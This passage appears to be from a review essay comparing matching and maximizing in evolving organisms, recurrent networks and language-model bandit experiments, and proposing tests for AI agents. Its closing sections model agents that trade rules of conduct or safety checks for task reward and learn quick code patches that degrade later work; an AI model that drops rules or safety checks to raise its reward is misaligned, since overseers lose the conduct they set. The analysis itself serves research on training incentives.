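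The agreement is less impressive because Chi had changed the organisms' usual settings. The monkeys switched colors often, so Chi made switching easier for the organisms by raising the mutation rate to 20% and weakening the effect of each reward. He also chose response ranges that were far apart as numbers but close in binary. For example, 128 and 896 differ in only two binary digits. Earlier simulations had shown that sensitivity falls when the ranges are closer in binary, so these choices probably helped lower it from 0.8 toward the monkey's value.

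The organisms also behaved like animals on ratio schedules. In McDowell and Klapes's *An evolutionary theory of behavior dynamics applied to concurrent ratio schedules* (2018), they tended to respond only to the option that required fewer responses per reward, as long as that requirement wasn't too large and the two requirements weren't too similar. The same rules therefore produced either divided effort or exclusive choice, depending on the kind of schedule.

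These organisms keep evolving as long as they act, so they have no separate training stage. They show that reward can produce matching by changing a very simple agent, but they are poor evidence about a trained model whose parameters are fixed.

### A network with frozen parameters

In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018) separated the two stages. They used a recurrent neural network, whose internal activity carries information from one step to the next. At each step the network received its last choice and reward, then chose again. A reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the network's parameters over many problems. They then froze the parameters and tested the network.

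One of their tasks was based on the experiment in which Lau and Glimcher's monkeys had matched. The network's parameters were frozen, but its choice ratios still followed the reward ratios much as the monkeys' had, even for reward settings left out of training. Since its parameters could not change, the network must have kept track of recent rewards in its internal activity.

Wang and colleagues call this probability matching, but their graph plots the ratio of choices against the ratio of rewards obtained, which is the relationship in Herrnstein's law. They aimed to reproduce the general pattern, not to fit the monkeys' data closely, so the comparison depends mainly on how similar the graphs look.

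The network may well have been maximizing. On this task, choosing each target in proportion to its yield earns close to the maximum, so training a network to earn more should lead it to match. When the researchers trained the same kind of network on options with fixed odds, it tried both and then settled on the better one. It did this faster if the two options' odds had always added up to 100% during training.

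How a trained network responds to rewards depends on the problems it was trained on. With enough training on a choice between a variable-interval (VI) and a variable-ratio (VR) schedule, a network whose internal activity can record how long ago it last chose the VI option might learn to choose that option only occasionally. That experiment would be a better test of whether networks match, because matching and maximizing would require different choices.

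### Language models and fixed odds

Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, gave three language models a two-armed bandit task. They told each model it was a space explorer looking for gold coins on Planet X or Planet Y. Before each choice, the model received a list of its earlier trips and what it had found, and it had to answer with a single letter. They ran each condition 200 times, with 100 choices per run, at four settings for how random the model's output was. The results below are for the least random setting.

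| | DeepSeek | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices of the better planet, when the planets paid 75% and 25% of the time | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Chance of switching after finding nothing, same odds | 2% | 10% | 1% |
| Runs with at least 80% of choices on one planet, when both paid 25% of the time | 97% | 90% | 95% |

The models rarely rechecked the planet they had abandoned, which Wang, Ward and Zhang describe as rigid behavior, though rechecking gains little when the odds never change. Always choosing the better planet would earn a reward on an average of 75 trips out of 100, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini averaged 73 and 74. When both planets rewarded 25% of trips, settling on one did not reduce the reward on average.

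Rigidity would do more harm if the odds changed, or if a model settled early on the worse planet. The experiment doesn't show how often models would settle on the worse planet, because Planet X was always the better one and the models nearly always tried it first.

These results can't show whether the models match or maximize, because a model that always chose the better planet would do both. The same is true of pigeons' choices between two VR schedules. GPT-4.1 made 96% of its trips to the better planet and got about 99% of its rewards there, close to the 100% that both rules require. The results count against probability matching, which would have led to only 75% of trips going to the better planet.

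At the most random setting, Gemini chose the better planet only 65% of the time. A reader could mistake that result for undermatching, even though it comes from a setting that makes the output less predictable.

Lim, Damerla and colleagues (2025) tested four small open models in *TextBandit*, again with fixed odds. They report that one model chose the best option 89% of the time, while the others ranged from 25% to 38%, near the 32% for random choice. These figures are hard to trust because they match each model's reported reward total divided by its 12,500 choices, and no model could average 0.89 rewards per choice when the best option paid only 65% of the time.

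Researchers have also tested newer models, though not on learning from rewards. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) asked six models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, to choose one letter with a stated probability and another letter the rest of the time. None did this reliably without a tool that supplied random numbers, even when shown their past choices.

One version of a separate game gave the models little reason to prefer either option. The three commercial models chose whichever option the prompt listed first in at least 348 of 360 replies. Foster varied the order, so each option got about half of the choices.

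An average can therefore look like a mixture when hardly any mixing took place. This also happened in the planet task with equal odds, where DeepSeek's average at one setting was an even split, but its share of choices varied between runs with a standard deviation of 45 percentage points. Most runs must have gone almost entirely to one planet or the other. Baum's flock of wild pigeons raised the same problem, which can be solved by checking whether each individual matches.

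### A test with rewards that wait

No one seems to have published a test of a language model with rewards that stay available until the model collects them, though in such a large literature one could easily have been missed. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Lv and Xie, 2026) covers more than 100 papers and lists fixed, drifting and adversarial rewards as the usual kinds of environment. A reward that becomes more likely while the agent is choosing something else doesn't fit neatly into any of these.

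Such a test would need only a small change to the planet task. Suppose Planet X pays on 30% of visits. Before each trip, a coin has a 20% chance of appearing on Planet Y, where it stays until the model visits. Y can hold only one coin at a time.

| Strategy | Share of choices to Y | Rewards per 100 trips |
|---|---|---|
| Always X | 0% | 30.0 |
| Four trips to X, then one to Y | 20% | 37.4 |
| Best weighted coin | 21% | 35.1 |
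| Strict alternation | 50% | 33.0 |
| Matching by weighted coin | 58% | 30.0 |
| Always Y | 100% | 20.0 |

A model that maximized would visit Y about once every five trips, and one that matched while using both planets would visit it more than half the time. Momentary maximizing would produce strict alternation. With 200 runs of 100 trips, chance would typically shift the average total by only about a third of a reward, so the experiment could tell these strategies apart.

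The models in the planet task rarely rechecked an option, so they might settle on X. That would satisfy the matching law but leave a fifth of the available reward uncollected. Researchers should also compare prompts that explain how Y works with prompts that don't, because a model given the rule could work out a good strategy without learning from its rewards.

### Copies that share a risk

A different kind of matching can arise when rewards determine which copies of an agent survive. In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) model a population of copies that must each choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. In each generation, only one of these choices is rewarded, and it is the same one for every copy. Each copy that made the rewarded choice produces *m* new copies, and the rest produce none.

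Suppose the task is rewarded in 80% of generations and good conduct in the other 20%. A single copy is most likely to be rewarded if it always chooses the task. But if every copy does this, the population disappears the first time good conduct is rewarded. The table shows what happens to 1,000 copies over five generations when *m* is 2 and the task is rewarded in four of the five.

| Share of copies that choose the task | Long-run chance that a copy earns the reward | Copies after five generations |
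|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1,000 |
| 80% | 68% | 2,621 |
| 95% | 77% | 1,303 |
| 100% | 80% | 0 |

More generally, let *p* be the fraction of generations that reward the task and *f* the share of copies that choose it. The population is multiplied by *mf* when the task brings the reward and by *m*(1 − *f*) when conduct does. Its average logarithmic growth per generation is

log *m* + *p* log *f* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *f*).

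Long-run growth is highest when *f* = *p*, which here means an 80–20 division of copies. In a situation where humans never reward the task action, the best share for that action is zero.

The proof holds only if the chances of each reward stay the same from one generation to the next and the agents' actions do not affect them. All copies must face the same outcome, and a copy that makes the wrong choice must leave no descendants. The population must also be large enough for the shares to be exact.

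The shared outcome matters most. If each copy's reward depended on a separate draw, the population would grow fastest when every copy chose the task. If the copies shared an outcome only half the time, the population would grow fastest when 88% of them chose the task.

This is probability matching and not Herrnstein's law, because the task receives 80% of the choices but supplies 94% of the rewards.

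With the same odds, training would instead push an ordinary policy-gradient learner toward choosing the task with the higher return every time, because that task's return is higher however often the learner chooses it. The 80–20 result applies to AI systems only to the extent that developers or users keep and discard whole copies, as in the model. Brennan and colleagues argue that this already happens, for example when a training loop keeps only the rewarded instances. But training that averages rewards over many separate tasks spreads the risk, which weakens the reason for copies to differ.

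Brennan and colleagues also consider an agent that learns how to divide its choices by counting how often each action has brought the reward. They call this socialization when the rewards come from human judgments. With enough experience, the agent's choices approach the proportions that humans reward. Later training that rewards only success at the task can undo this, but this takes longer if the agent has had more experience with human rewards.

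Suppose an agent has seen 100 human judgments, 80 of which favored good conduct, and chooses in proportion to its counts. After 60 further rewards for the task alone, it would choose the task half the time. With 1,000 judgments in the same proportions, it would need 600 such rewards to reach that point. The agent would start breaking the rule more often well before then, and an agent that forgot old judgments would change faster. The researchers' experiments with small neural networks suggest that memory matters in this way, but they don't establish that deployed language models work like this.

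### Agents with competing rewards

The animal research is most useful for predicting what happens when an agent's training ignores the later effects of its choices. Suppose an agent handles a long series of programming tasks on the same code. A quick patch earns 1 point and a careful fix earns 0.8, but each patch makes the code messier, which lowers the score on each of the next ten tasks by 0.05 points. An agent that always patches averages 0.5 points per task, compared with 0.8 for one that always makes careful fixes.

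If training credits each choice only with the points from the same task, the patch always looks better by 0.2 points. The agent will learn to patch every time, much like the people who kept pressing the quicker key. It satisfies the matching law by using only one option, and it gives up more than a third of the reward. If the credit also includes points from the next four tasks, the two choices look equally good, and if it extends any further, the careful fix looks better. But if every training episode starts with clean code and ends after one task, the points a patch loses on later tasks never show up in training, so extending the credit can't help.

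An agent can also miss rewards because it lacks information about its own past choices. In the planet test with waiting coins, an agent that had no record of when it last visited Y couldn't follow the pattern of four trips to X and one to Y. At best, it could choose at random with the right probabilities and get 35.1 rewards per 100 trips. If its learning rule also didn't account for how visits to Y lower the return there, it would drift toward matching and get only 30. Recurrent networks, and language models given a full list of past choices, can have the information that Sakai and Fukai's analysis requires, but they still have to learn to use it.

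An agent is expected to pursue only one reward when neither activity becomes less rewarding as the agent does more of it. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for each completed task and 0.5 for each safety check, and both take the same time. Both matching and maximizing predict that the agent will spend all its time on tasks, rather than dividing it 2 to 1, provided it has tried both activities enough to compare them. The agent would still do only tasks if a check earned 0.9 points, but it would switch entirely to checks if a check earned 1.1. Training that deliberately keeps the agent's choices varied could make this switch more gradual.

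The developer could get a stable mixture by rewarding a check only when it finds a problem. If problems build up between checks, frequent checks will earn fewer points each on average, as on a VI schedule. An agent that matched would then check more often than an agent that maximized its points, for the same reason that pigeons spent too much time on the VI key in the VI–VR experiments.

Even a steady 80–20 split between completing tasks and behaving well would be weak evidence of matching. An agent that can tell which situations reward good conduct could produce that split by always behaving well in those situations and always completing the task in the others. Researchers would have to look at its choices within each kind of situation to find out whether it mixes the two at all.
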